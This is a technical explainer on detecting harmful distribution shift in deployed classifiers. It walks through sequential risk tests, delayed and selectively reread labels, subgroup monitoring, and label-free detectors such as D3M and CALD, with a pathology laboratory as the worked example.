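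If the loss is real, the factory can weaken the correction and repeat the test. Carvalho and colleagues found that performance first rose and then fell as they increased the weight of their penalty, and that at a very high weight normal and abnormal digits became hard to tell apart. The best weight for the average defect may be too high for a rare one, so the factory should check the burnt parts separately when choosing the weight.

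Sometimes lamps and burns change the picture in the same way, so no setting works. The factory then needs another measurement. A grey card in the corner of every photograph, for example, would record the colour of the light separately from the colour of the part.

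## Tracking the error rate when labels arrive

When a new stain and a new scanner change the slides in the same way, a laboratory can tell them apart using correct diagnoses, but not using any score computed from the images. If pathologists later confirm the diagnosis of some slides, the laboratory can count the classifier's errors and check whether the error rate has risen.

But error counts also vary by chance, so the laboratory needs a test that separates a real rise from bad luck.

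### A test for harm instead of change

Podkopaev and Ramdas start by assuming the shift is harmless, R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ε, and raise an alarm only when the data rule out that assumption.

They argue that, for an alarm, whether a shift is harmful matters more than whether it is covariate or label shift. The assumptions that define those two types are hard to verify and often false. In an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common while mutations change its symptoms. In one of their simulations of label shift, two classes of points overlap, and the best classifier for the training data misclassifies about 6% of one class and 33% of the other. If the harder class grows from 25% to 75% of the data, the overall error rate doubles from 13% to 26%. If it shrinks to 10%, the error rate falls to 9%.

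Not everyone would want an alarm for the first of these changes, because the classifier is as good at each class as before. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, count such alarms as false. They track the accuracy on each class separately, which a change in the class mix alone does not affect. In their simulations with two classes, when only the mix changed, the false alarm rate, counted this way, rose by up to 70 percentage points for a standard detector that watches the overall error rate. It did not rise for their own detectors. The laboratory could reasonably track both the overall error rate and the accuracy on each class, since patients receive more wrong diagnoses whatever the cause, but the repair depends on the cause.

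Podkopaev and Ramdas' test has four steps.

1. Before deployment, measure the error rate on labelled source data and compute an upper bound U on the true source risk. The bound may be too low with probability at most δ_S.
2. After each new label, or each batch of labels, compute a lower bound L on the target risk. The probability that L is ever too high, at any time, must be at most δ_T.
3. Raise an alarm if L > U + ε.
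4. Otherwise keep going. The test has no planned end.

If the shift is harmless and both bounds are correct, then L ≤ R_T ≤ R_S + ε ≤ U + ε, so there is no alarm. A false alarm requires at least one bound to be wrong, which happens with probability at most δ_S + δ_T.

### Why daily checks need a stricter bound

An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate keeps that rate only if the laboratory runs it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. With 20 such tests on separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Daily checks of a growing data set reuse earlier data, so the chance rises more slowly, but it still increases with each check.

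Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this with simulated coin flips. They used an ordinary lower bound that should be wrong 10% of the time, and recomputed it as the flips came in. The share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%. Dividing the permitted 10% among all the checks fixes the problem, but it treats overlapping checks as unrelated. The resulting bounds were much looser, so a real rise would take longer to detect.

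A time-uniform bound holds at every sample size at once. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets that the error rate is above some limit m. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each label multiplies it by

1 + λ(z − m),

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the label arrives. If the error rate is really m or less, the gambler cannot expect to gain. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. "Ever" covers all the checks, so the laboratory can look as often as it likes. The lower bound L is the smallest m that the gambler's winnings have not yet ruled out.

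### How many labels an alarm takes

Suppose a classifier got 10% of 2,000 labelled source cases wrong. The tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the total false alarm probability of 5% is split equally, so δ_S = δ_T = 0.025. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of values between 0 and 1, gives

U = 0.10 + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 2,000)) = 0.130.

Adding the tolerance puts the alarm line at 18.0%. If the true error rate becomes 25%, the lower bound has to come within 7 points of the observed rate. For a one-off test, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 380 labels. For continuous monitoring, a time-uniform bound that Shekhar and Ramdas give in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) becomes, for right-or-wrong answers,

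L = observed error rate − 0.85 √((ln ln 2t + 3.84) / t),

where t is the number of labels so far. It crosses the line after about 870 labels. The table gives the number of labels needed when the observed error rate matches the true one.

| True error rate after the shift | One-off test | Time-uniform test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 130 | 290 |
| 25% | 380 | 870 |
| 20% | 4,800 | 11,500 |
| 17% | no alarm | no alarm |

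The last row shows a weakness of this method. An error rate of 17% is harmful because it is 7 points above the source rate, but it falls below the alarm line, which allows for uncertainty in the source rate. More source data would narrow the 3-point margin, though halving it takes four times as many cases.

Hoeffding's inequality also allows for more random variation than a fairly accurate classifier produces, so a test based on betting does better. With m = 0.18 and λ = 0.5, each error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.41 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.91. At a true error rate of 25%, the wealth grows by about 1.5% per label and typically reaches 1/0.025 = 40 after about 250 labels. Because λ = 0.5 is nearly the best bet for an error rate of 25%, a gambler who doesn't know the new rate would usually need more labels.

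### What the test flagged in experiments

Podkopaev and Ramdas used the overlapping classes to check the test at 20 different class mixes, with 1,000 labelled source points and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Each run had up to 2,000 points from the new distribution, in batches of 50. The betting bounds detected harmful mixes most often and needed the fewest points.

They also ran the test on handwritten digits, with a small network trained on clean images and a tolerance of 10 points. Of the three distortions they show (motion blur, a zigzag line drawn across the digit, and moving the digit sideways), only the sideways move was consistently harmful, though a person would probably find it the easiest to read. In another experiment, a classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and a set without the right label counted as an error. Only the thickest of three levels of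 fog consistently raised an alarm.

Conformal test martingales, included for comparison, also use betting and labels but test for any departure from data that all come from one distribution. They behaved much the same under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. They did not detect a harmful shift that was present from the first point, because the data never changed after that.

### When the error rate rises late

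If the error rate can change over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average error rate since deployment, using a bound that allows for drift. A long period of low error then delays detection of a later failure. Suppose the classifier in the worked example runs at 10% error for 2,000 labelled cases before its error rate jumps to 25%. The average takes about 2,300 more cases to reach the 18% threshold, and the lower bound takes longer to cross it.

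Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the risk has exceeded a limit at any moment, rather than on average. Their gambler stops betting while past losses look acceptable. Late shifts still take longer to detect, because earlier good results count as evidence against a problem. Using only a recent window speeds up detection but makes the test more sensitive to a few misleading cases. On satellite images from five years after the training period, their test had the shortest delays among the methods that controlled false alarms. Comparing the running average with the limit, without a statistical bound, raised some alarms too early.

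Shekhar and Ramdas solve the problem with two confidence sequences, which are series of time-uniform intervals for the error rate. The forward sequence starts with the first label. The backward sequence starts with the latest label and adds earlier ones, so its first intervals use only recent cases. As long as the error rate stays constant, both sequences should contain it. After a change they converge to different values, and the monitor raises an alarm when they no longer overlap. To detect only harm, the monitor checks whether the backward sequence's lower bound exceeds the forward sequence's upper bound. Shekhar and Ramdas count any rise in the loss as harmful, so a laboratory with a tolerance of ε would have to require a gap of at least ε between these bounds.

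The expected delay no longer grows with the length of the good period, if that period was long enough to measure the old error rate. In return, the laboratory has to accept occasional false alarms. If each sequence may fail with probability α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2 labels. With α = 0.001, this lower bound is only about 500 labels, or two and a half days for a laboratory that labels 200 slides a day. With α = 0.00001, it is about 50,000 labels, or 250 days.

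This extra protection adds fairly little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Making the guarantee 100 times stronger lengthens the delay by about two thirds at most. The size of the harm matters much more. The delay is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the rise in the error rate, so a rise half as large takes about four times as long to detect. Shekhar and Ramdas found the same relationship in simulations. A laboratory that wants to detect a rise of 2 points quickly therefore needs far more labels than one that worries only about a rise of 15.

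### Making a few labels go further

Confirmed diagnoses are expensive, but a second model can guess the diagnosis of every slide for very little. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses such guesses without trusting them. Its method, PPRM, estimates the error rate as

η × (disagreement on unlabelled slides) + (true error rate on labelled slides) − η × (disagreement on labelled slides),

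where "disagreement" is how often the classifier's answer differs from the second model's guess, and η sets how much weight the guesses get.

For example, suppose the classifier disagrees with the second model on 14% of 1,500 unlabelled slides. On 100 slides with confirmed diagnoses, it disagrees on 15% but is wrong on 20%. The disagreement rate therefore understates the error rate by 5 points on the labelled slides, and with η = 1 the corrected estimate is 14% + 5% = 19%. The labelled slides alone would give 20%, with a standard error of 4 points. If disagreement and true error differ on 9 of the 100 labelled slides, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.1 points.

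The correction is right on average even if the second model is bad, because that model's mistakes affect both disagreement terms equally. PPRM uses this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas' test and keeps the same limit on false alarms, δ_S + δ_T. The guarantee requires some true labels at every step, drawn from the same distribution as the unlabelled cases, and a weight η chosen only from earlier data.

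A bad second model can still delay the alarm. The corrected estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, so its bound must allow for a wider range of values. PPRM raises the alarm sooner only if the second model's guesses reduce the random variation enough to make up for this.

In the experiments, each step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. The total false alarm probability was 25%, much higher than in the worked example.

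| Task | Average risk crosses the limit | Alarm with PPRM | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| A language model given harder questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

PPRM cut the delay by about 20% on photographs and 12% on questions. The alarm came sooner with a better second model. On the questions, PPRM raised it at step 509 on average with a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. These reductions are useful but modest, so a laboratory that can obtain more confirmed diagnoses should do that first.

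### Labels that arrive late

If every diagnosis arrives two weeks late, every alarm that depends on those diagnoses is also two weeks late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, falls by more than 5%. With instant labels, the monitor raised an alarm soon after the model began to fail. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental health outcomes, it raised no alarm during the simulation. In such cases the laboratory needs a monitor that works without labels, like the one in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024).

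Unequal delays can also distort the measured error rate. Suppose the laboratory reads 160 healthy slides a day with 2% errors and 40 tumour slides with 17% errors, or 5% overall. If pathologists confirm healthy slides within a day but tumours only after two weeks, the measured rate is 2% for the first two weeks. It climbs to 5% when the tumour diagnoses start arriving, although nothing has changed. The laboratory can avoid this by grouping slides by the day it scanned them and scoring each day only once all of that day's diagnoses are in.

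How much this matters depends on the measure. In one simulated run by Prati and de Faria, positives took 60 steps to confirm and negatives took 5. Recall, the share of positives that the model finds, was 86% on the confirmed cases when the true figure was 71%. But recall uses only the positives, so slow confirmation mainly makes the estimate out of date. Over 200 runs of another simulation with the same delays, the average bias in recall was close to zero.

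### Labels only for flagged slides

Pathologists may reread only the slides that a detector flags. Suppose the classifier gets 50 of 1,000 slides wrong, and the detector flags 100 slides, 30 of them wrong. The error rate on the reread slides is 30%, six times the true rate of 5%. Rereading only flagged slides can also hide errors, which is more dangerous. If a new stain causes confident errors that the detector doesn't flag, nobody rereads those slides and the measured error rate doesn't change.

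Rereading a random sample of the unflagged slides corrects this. If pathologists reread one in ten of the 900 unflagged slides, they should find about 2 of the 20 errors among them. Each error found counts as ten because each reread slide stands for ten. The estimated error rate is then (30 + 20) / 1,000, or 5%. This estimate is right on average but noisy, with a standard error of about 1.4 points from the audit alone. The alarm's bounds must also allow for single errors that count as ten.

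Prati and de Faria tested this kind of weighting in a simulation where the model's own decisions determined which labels arrived. Recall computed from the available labels was 43 points too low on average. Weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of getting a label reduced the bias to 3 points. Filling in the missing labels with the model's calibrated probabilities reduced it to about 1 point and gave much steadier results. Filling in labels is riskier after a shift, however, because the bias grows with any error in the probabilities.

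Weighting works only if the laboratory knows each slide's chance of being reread and that chance is never zero. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) requires the same for every type of input. Its method reserves part of a fixed label budget for regular audits and uses more labels for a few batches after surprising results. PPRM also needs random rereads, because rereading only flagged slides would give the wrong correction.

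### Averages that hide a failing group

Suppose one clinic supplies 5% of the laboratory's slides, and the error rate on those slides rises from 5% to 40%. The overall error rate rises by only 1.75 percentage points, which is within a tolerance of 2 points. The shift is harmless by that definition, although the classifier has become nearly useless to the clinic. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also warns that average performance can stay stable while performance changes for some patients.

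The simplest solution is a separate test for each group, such as each clinic, scanner and diagnosis. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) finds groups in the training data and compares the model's recent performance on each with its performance in a reference period. Running more tests creates more chances of a false alarm, so each test needs a stricter limit. According to *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), dividing the permitted false alarm probability among the groups lengthens a sequential test only modestly. In the worked example, if the alarm line stayed at 18%, dividing δ_T among 20 groups would raise the number of labels needed from about 870 to 1,200.

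Small groups are a bigger problem because random sampling yields few labels from each. If a clinic sends 5% of the slides, collecting 1,200 labels from it at random would take 24,000 labels in all. The laboratory can instead reread a larger share of that clinic's slides and give each one less weight in the overall average.

The laboratory also has to know which groups to watch. If it doesn't, it can use the test in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025). The test first checks whether performance has dropped unacceptably for any sufficiently large group, then searches for the variables that could explain the drop. A group below the minimum size can still go unnoticed, so the laboratory should separately test any small group it already worries about.

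## Judging harm when no labels arrive

Without confirmed diagnoses, a batch monitor has only the slides and the classifier's outputs. These are usually enough to show that the slides have changed. They are much less reliable for judging whether the classifier now makes more errors, and they cannot reveal errors caused by concept shift.

### Why concept shift is invisible

When pathologists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, the slides and the classifier's outputs stay the same. If a monitor that uses only the slides and outputs raises a false alarm in 5% of months under the old criteria, it will also raise an alarm in 5% of months under the new ones. A larger sample or a better network cannot help detect the change, because the same unlabelled slides are consistent with both the old and the new diagnoses.

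*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) lists concept shift as undetectable without labels. A label-free monitor has to assume that the correct answer for each input stays the same.

### Only the mistake region matters

That assumption holds under covariate shift, so the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, its mistake region, also stays the same. The error rate is the share of the data that falls inside this region. Suppose the mistake region holds 10% of the training distribution.

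| Change | Share of data that moved | Share in the mistake region | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Outside the region, half of the inputs disappear and the other half become twice as common | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| Inputs move from outside the region into it | 15% | 25% | 25% |

The reshuffle outside the region is harmless, but it moves three times as much data as the harmful change, so a novelty test would probably detect it more easily.

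Nguyen and colleagues state this as a lemma. If Δ is the rise in the error rate, then

Δ = E_P[(r − 1) · ℓ],

where E_P is the average over the training distribution, r = Q(x, y) / P(x, y) is how many times more common a case has become, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Correct answers have ℓ = 0, so changes in how common they are contribute nothing. In the harmful example, cases in the mistake region become 2.5 times as common, and Δ = 10% × (2.5 − 1) = 15 percentage points.

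The lemma applies only if every case seen in deployment could also have appeared in training, so it does not cover new classes such as small-cell carcinoma. Slides from these classes add directly to the error.

If the laboratory knew its mistake region, it could measure harm without labels by counting the slides inside it. Most monitors instead react to changes anywhere in feature space. A feature score that happened to pick out the mistake region would track harm well, so Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that no monitor built on features can track harm perfectly is a little too broad. But without labels, nobody can confirm that a score still picks out that region after a shift. The practical question for each method is therefore what it uses as a stand-in for the mistake region.

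### Tests for any change

A two-sample test compares old and new inputs directly, without a stand-in for the missing labels. It starts by assuming that both samples come from the same distribution, and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. Such tests work poorly on raw images, which have thousands of dimensions, so engineers usually compress the images first.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared several ways of detecting shift on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The methods included standard compression, the outputs of the label classifier, and a domain classifier, which learns to tell old images from new ones. The shifts included added noise, adversarial attacks and the removal of images from one class, and the samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images. Testing the outputs of a pretrained classifier worked best. For the laboratory's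 three labels, one version works as follows.

1. Collect the classifier's three probabilities for each old and new slide.
2. For each label, compare the old and new probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of old slides and 45% of new ones have a "no tumour" probability below 0.5, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points.
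3. Raise an alarm if any of the three p-values is below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. Dividing by three keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%.

Testing the classifier's outputs has the advantage of ignoring changes that don't affect them. But the outputs can change without a loss of accuracy. A screening campaign that brings in many healthy patients makes "no tumour" more common, and the test may raise an alarm even though the error rate falls. The test can also miss a loss of accuracy. A new stain might make the classifier mistake some adenocarcinomas for squamous cell carcinomas and an equal number of squamous cell carcinomas for adenocarcinomas. The outputs could then have the same distribution as before, and the test would not detect the errors.

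More data makes alarms about harmless shifts more likely. Suppose a new scanner brightens slides by 0.05 standard deviations. With 100 old and 100 new slides, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations, so a test on brightness would probably miss the change. With 10,000 of each, the standard error is 0.014, and the test will almost certainly detect the change, even though no pathologist would notice it.

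Rabanser and colleagues suggest a test for whether a shift is "malignant". An expert labels the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, and the engineer checks the model's accuracy on them. This takes only a few labels, but it can badly overstate the harm. Suppose pathologists reread the 50 most unusual of 1,000 slides and find that the model got 15 wrong, a rate of 30%. If the model still gets 5% of the other 950 wrong, its overall error rate is only about 6.3%, which is within a tolerance of 2 points over the original 5%.

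A random sample of 50 slides would give an unbiased estimate, though with a standard error of more than 3 points. The unusual slides are better for finding out what has changed than for measuring how much it matters.

### A second model that predicts errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* describes a more direct stand-in for the mistake region. A second model, the error estimator, learns to predict the size of the first model's error. Predicting the error can be easier than the original task. If a classifier does badly mainly on slides from one clinic, the estimator only has to recognise that clinic's slides, not diagnose them.

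1. Train the estimator on labelled cases that the first model did not train on.
2. On further labelled cases, choose one threshold for a high true error and another for a high estimated error. Consider only pairs of thresholds for which fewer than 20% of the flagged cases are false flags, and choose the pair that catches the largest share of high-error cases.
3. In use, track the share of cases that the estimator flags. Subtract the share of false flags from step 2 and a margin for chance.
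4. Raise an alarm when the result exceeds the original share of correctly flagged cases by more than the tolerance and a further margin.

The margins come from time-uniform bounds like those in Podkopaev and Ramdas' test, so the laboratory can check after every slide.

Suppose the estimator flags 10% of the labelled cases, with 8 points being real high errors and 2 points false flags. After a change of scanner, it flags 25%. Leaving out the margins, the method gives an estimate that at least 23% of cases now have high errors. This is right only if false flags still make up no more than 2% of all cases. If the new images resemble difficult ones but the first model reads them correctly, the extra 15 points are all false flags and the alarm is false. The guarantee on false alarms therefore depends on this assumption. The researchers found only small violations of it in their experiments.

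The estimator does not have to be very accurate. In tests on four tabular datasets, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the first model's errors. Across more than 7,000 artificial shifts, the method still detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false.

Real shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained models on 2014 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected just 1% of the harmful shifts.

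The method works best when the labelled data already contain the cases that later become common. In one experiment, a network did poorly on photographs of blond men, and the shift added more of them. The estimator trained on labelled photographs from the same collection, so it could learn about this group in advance. A laboratory with a new stain has no labelled slides in that stain, so its estimator has to extrapolate, as the classifier does.

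### Disagreement between models that fit the old data

Another stand-in is the set of inputs on which equally good models disagree. Models that all fit the training data well usually agree on familiar slides but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. When two models give different diagnoses for the same slide, at least one is wrong.

Detectron (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) applies this idea by training a few extra models to stay correct on the training data while disagreeing with the original model as often as possible on the new batch. If they can disagree with it much more often than they can on a familiar batch, Detectron raises an alarm. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out that Detectron needs the original training data wherever it runs, which may break privacy rules, and has to train again for every check.

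Their own method, D3M, avoids both.

1. **Train.** Build the classifier with a Bayesian last layer, which produces a probability distribution over the logits instead of a single set of them. The classifier's normal answer, the base answer, is the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** Take a batch of familiar slides that played no part in training. Draw random logits for each slide, turn them into probabilities, and draw a random label from those probabilities. The share of slides whose random label differs from the base answer is the disagreement rate. Do this 5,000 times and keep the highest rate. Repeat the whole step for 1,000 batches to learn the normal range of this maximum.
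3. **Deploy.** Compute the same maximum for a new batch, and raise an alarm if it is above, say, 90% of the familiar values.

For example, if 90% of familiar batches have a maximum below 22% and a new batch reaches 30%, D3M raises an alarm.

D3M is in effect a batch test on maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is an older method. At the default sampling temperature of 1, the chance that a random label differs from the base answer is exactly 1 minus the slide's MSP, so the average disagreement rate is 1 minus the batch's average MSP. Keeping the highest of 5,000 rates mostly adds an allowance for chance. D3M will therefore miss a stain that makes the classifier confidently wrong.

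### What D3M assumes

Nguyen and colleagues prove limits on D3M's false alarms and missed shifts, but only for an idealised version that can search every model with a low error on the training distribution. The proofs also use an unusual definition of harm. A shift counts as "deteriorating" if some equally good model disagrees with the classifier more on the new data than on the old, even though the classifier's answers may all still be right. With a flexible network, such a model exists for most shifts, so the guarantee against false alarms doesn't cover many shifts that the laboratory would call harmless.

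The lemma meant to connect this definition to real errors can never apply to a real shift, so the case for D3M has to come from experiments. The lemma assumes that there is no concept shift and that at most a share κ of the data has moved. Disagreement and harm are then equivalent if disagreement between two models rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error on the old data. But the two models disagree on a fixed set of inputs, so moving at most a share κ of the data can raise their disagreement by at most κ, which is below that threshold.

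According to the theory, a better classifier is easier to monitor for harmful shift. Rival models can disagree with a poor classifier just as much on familiar data as on new data, so a harmful shift may not stand out.

### D3M on benchmarks and hospital records

The table shows how often Detectron and D3M raised an alarm on three shifts that reduce accuracy, for different batch sizes.

| Shift | Detectron, 10 cases | D3M, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 200 cases |
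|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 24% | 38% | 82% | 69% | 99% |
| New photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes | 37% | 40% | 83% | 74% | 99% |
| Lymph-node tissue from another hospital | 97% | 89% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

With 200 cases, D3M detected nearly every shift, and it needed far fewer to detect the tissue shift. But its results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease with 50 cases. The researchers also kept training until ten runs had a false alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, and counted only those. A laboratory should likewise measure the false alarm rate on fresh familiar slides before relying on D3M, and recalibrate if the rate is too high.

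Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, using about 900 features such as laboratory results, age and diagnoses. They trained the model on older admissions and monitored it in half-year periods from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, while the competing methods raised more. This is the more valuable result because D3M is supposed to ignore harmless change.

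The harmful-shift test of D3M used a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. Performance dropped clearly, and every method, including D3M, detected the change. The two groups are extremely different. The death rate was 0.8% among the younger patients and 7.8% among the older ones, so even a model that always predicted survival would have made almost ten times as many errors on the older group.

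### CALD, step by step

In 2026, some of the same researchers published a disagreement method called CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement). It monitors prior-fitted networks, which are trained on millions of artificial tables and can then classify the rows of a new table from labelled example rows supplied by the user, without further training. Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on two such networks, TabPFN and TabICL. For images and text, another pretrained network first converted each item into a row of numbers.

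1. Set aside 128 labelled familiar cases, the anchor set.
2. Take a batch of 128 other familiar cases and record the network's answers. Their true labels are not necessary.
3. Adjust the network's final layers for 50 steps to reduce the sum of two losses. The anchor loss is the average of −log q(y | x) over the anchor set, where q is the network's probability for the true label y. The disagreement loss is the average of −log q(c | x) over the batch and over every class c except the recorded answer. It falls as the network abandons its answers.
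4. Record the final anchor loss, λ, and restore the network.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 50 familiar batches to find the normal range of λ.
6. Do the same with a new batch, and raise an alarm if λ is below 95% of the familiar values.

A low anchor loss raises the alarm because it suggests that the batch differs from the slides in the anchor set. If the batch contains familiar adenocarcinomas, training the network to stop calling them adenocarcinoma also worsens its answers on similar slides in the anchor set, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch looks very different, the network can change its answers on the batch without affecting the anchor set, and the anchor loss falls.

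In symbols, each step changes the anchor loss by about

−η(‖g_a‖² + g_a · g_e),

where η is the learning rate and g_a and g_e are the gradients of the anchor and disagreement losses. On familiar batches the two gradients tend to point in opposite directions, so g_a · g_e is negative and slows the fall.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under one condition, λ is lower on average for extreme shifts. That condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they checked it. But when they measured the gradients directly, the interference was weaker on shifted batches in nine of the ten, as the explanation predicts.

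### Fourteen shifts and a line at 4.8 points

The researchers used 14 datasets and called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table shows how often CALD and two simpler tests raised an alarm. Each test had a threshold that flagged about 5% of familiar batches. The MMD test measures the distance between old and new features, and the MSP test uses the network's confidence. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

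| Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | MSP | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | | | | | |
| Adult Income: men to women | −9.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes: emergency to planned admissions | −2.3 | 92% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Amazon: new reviewers | 1.5 | 8% | 13% | 22% | 34% |
| Credit Default: university to graduate school | 2.8 | 100% | 24% | 45% | 100% |
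| Folktables: one US state to another | 3.1 | 2% | 58% | 47% | 100% |
| Bank: before to after the 2008 Lehman collapse | 4.4 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA: reversed link between hair colour and sex | 4.5 | 73% | 3% | 37% | 46% |
| **Harmful** | | | | | |
| CivilComments: comments that mention identity groups | 7.4 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| Camelyon17: tissue from a new hospital | 8.9 | 19% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
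| Waterbirds: birds on unusual backgrounds | 11.6 | 46% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10.1: new photographs of known classes | 12.4 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Heart disease: Cleveland to Hungary | 15.6 | 71% | 71% | 74% | 100% |
| PACS: photographs to art, cartoons and sketches | 27.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype: forest at higher altitude | 83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MMD detects most of the harmful shifts, but it also flags every batch from five of the seven harmless ones. Other distance-based tests show the same pattern when averaged over the seven datasets in each group.

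| Test | Average alarm rate, harmful shifts | Average alarm rate, harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Domain classifier | 89% | 91% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86% | 86% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| GradOrth (fit with the main directions of the old features) | 76% | 36% |
| MSP | 95% | 55% |
| CALD, TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD, TabICL | 95% | 43% |

CALD with TabICL best balances catching harmful shifts with avoiding alarms on harmless ones, but its lead is modest. Plain MSP catches the same share of harmful shifts, but its alarm rate on harmless ones is 12 points higher. CALD with TabPFN does no better than GradOrth on harmful shifts and worse on harmless ones. Some of the paper's headline claims are based on whichever CALD version did better on each dataset, which a user couldn't know in advance.

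The researchers suggest that TabICL does better than TabPFN because its final layers are about ten times larger, which gives fine-tuning more capacity to separate subtle shifts. This would fit the result on tissue from a new hospital, where the alarm rate was 19% with TabPFN and 100% with TabICL.

The 4.8-point line is a limit on sampling noise and doesn't reflect how much harm an error does. It comes from √(ln(1/0.05) / 1,280) = 0.048, where 1,280 is the number of test cases. With 10,000 cases, the same formula would put the line at 1.7 points.

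A laboratory with a tolerance of 2 points would count the Credit Default, Folktables, Bank and CelebA shifts as harmful. CALD's alarms on Bank would then be correct, but the CelebA shift with TabICL, where it raised almost no alarms, would be a serious miss.

### Why CALD raises alarms on Diabetes and Bank

Accuracy rose by 2.3 points under the Diabetes shift, so the shift does not count as harmful at any tolerance for lost accuracy. Yet with TabPFN, λ fell further on average under this shift than it did on tissue from the new hospital, where accuracy dropped by 8.9 points. The size of the drop in λ is therefore a poor measure of how harmful a shift is.

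The mistake-region lemma explains how this can happen. Planned admissions differ from emergencies in nearly every column of the table, but most of the change involves patients whom the network classifies correctly. The Bank data include interest rates and consumer confidence, which changed abruptly after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Standard distance tests separate old data from new almost perfectly on both datasets. CALD is sensitive to the same differences, because a shift among correctly classified cases also changes how the two gradients interact.

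A simulation with two classes of points shows that CALD can ignore small harmless changes but not large ones. Rotating the boundary between the classes causes errors, while sliding all the points along the boundary causes none. CALD hardly reacted to a slide of 0.7 standard deviations, but it reacted to slides of 2.1 and 7.1.

### A guarantee that does not cover the table

If all settings stay fixed, CALD's false alarm rate on batches from the old distribution is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen rate and K is the number of calibration batches. With α = 5% and K = 50, this limit is about 7%. The guarantee covers only batches from the old distribution, so it does not limit alarms on harmless shifts.

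It also doesn't cover the procedure behind the table. For each dataset and network, Nguyen and colleagues tried three learning rates and chose the largest one that gave a stable difference in λ between familiar and shifted batches. Choosing the rate this way requires batches known to be shifted, which a laboratory doesn't have when it sets up a monitor.

The choice may matter most for the harmless shifts. In four cases, the rule found no stable rate and fell back to the smallest one. These cases, Adult Income with both networks, CelebA with TabICL and Folktables with TabPFN, also had the four lowest alarm rates in the table. In most of their runs, λ was higher for the shifted batches, and CALD ignores increases in λ. On Adult Income, λ separated men from women perfectly, so a test for changes in either direction would have raised an alarm every time.

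The researchers report that a fixed learning rate gives similar detection on average and keeps false alarms on familiar data close to the limit, so a laboratory should use that version. Detection may still change a lot on individual datasets, so the laboratory should also test this version on a harmless shift of its own, such as archived slides from a new scanner.

### Confidence as a check on the alarm

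To remove some of the harmless alarms, Nguyen and colleagues propose a second measure,

μ = (average probability of the true label on the anchor set) − (average MSP on the new batch).

If these averages are 94% and 86%, the estimated drop in accuracy is 8 percentage points. The combined monitor raises an alarm only when λ is unusually low and μ is above a threshold. The second condition can remove alarms but never add them.

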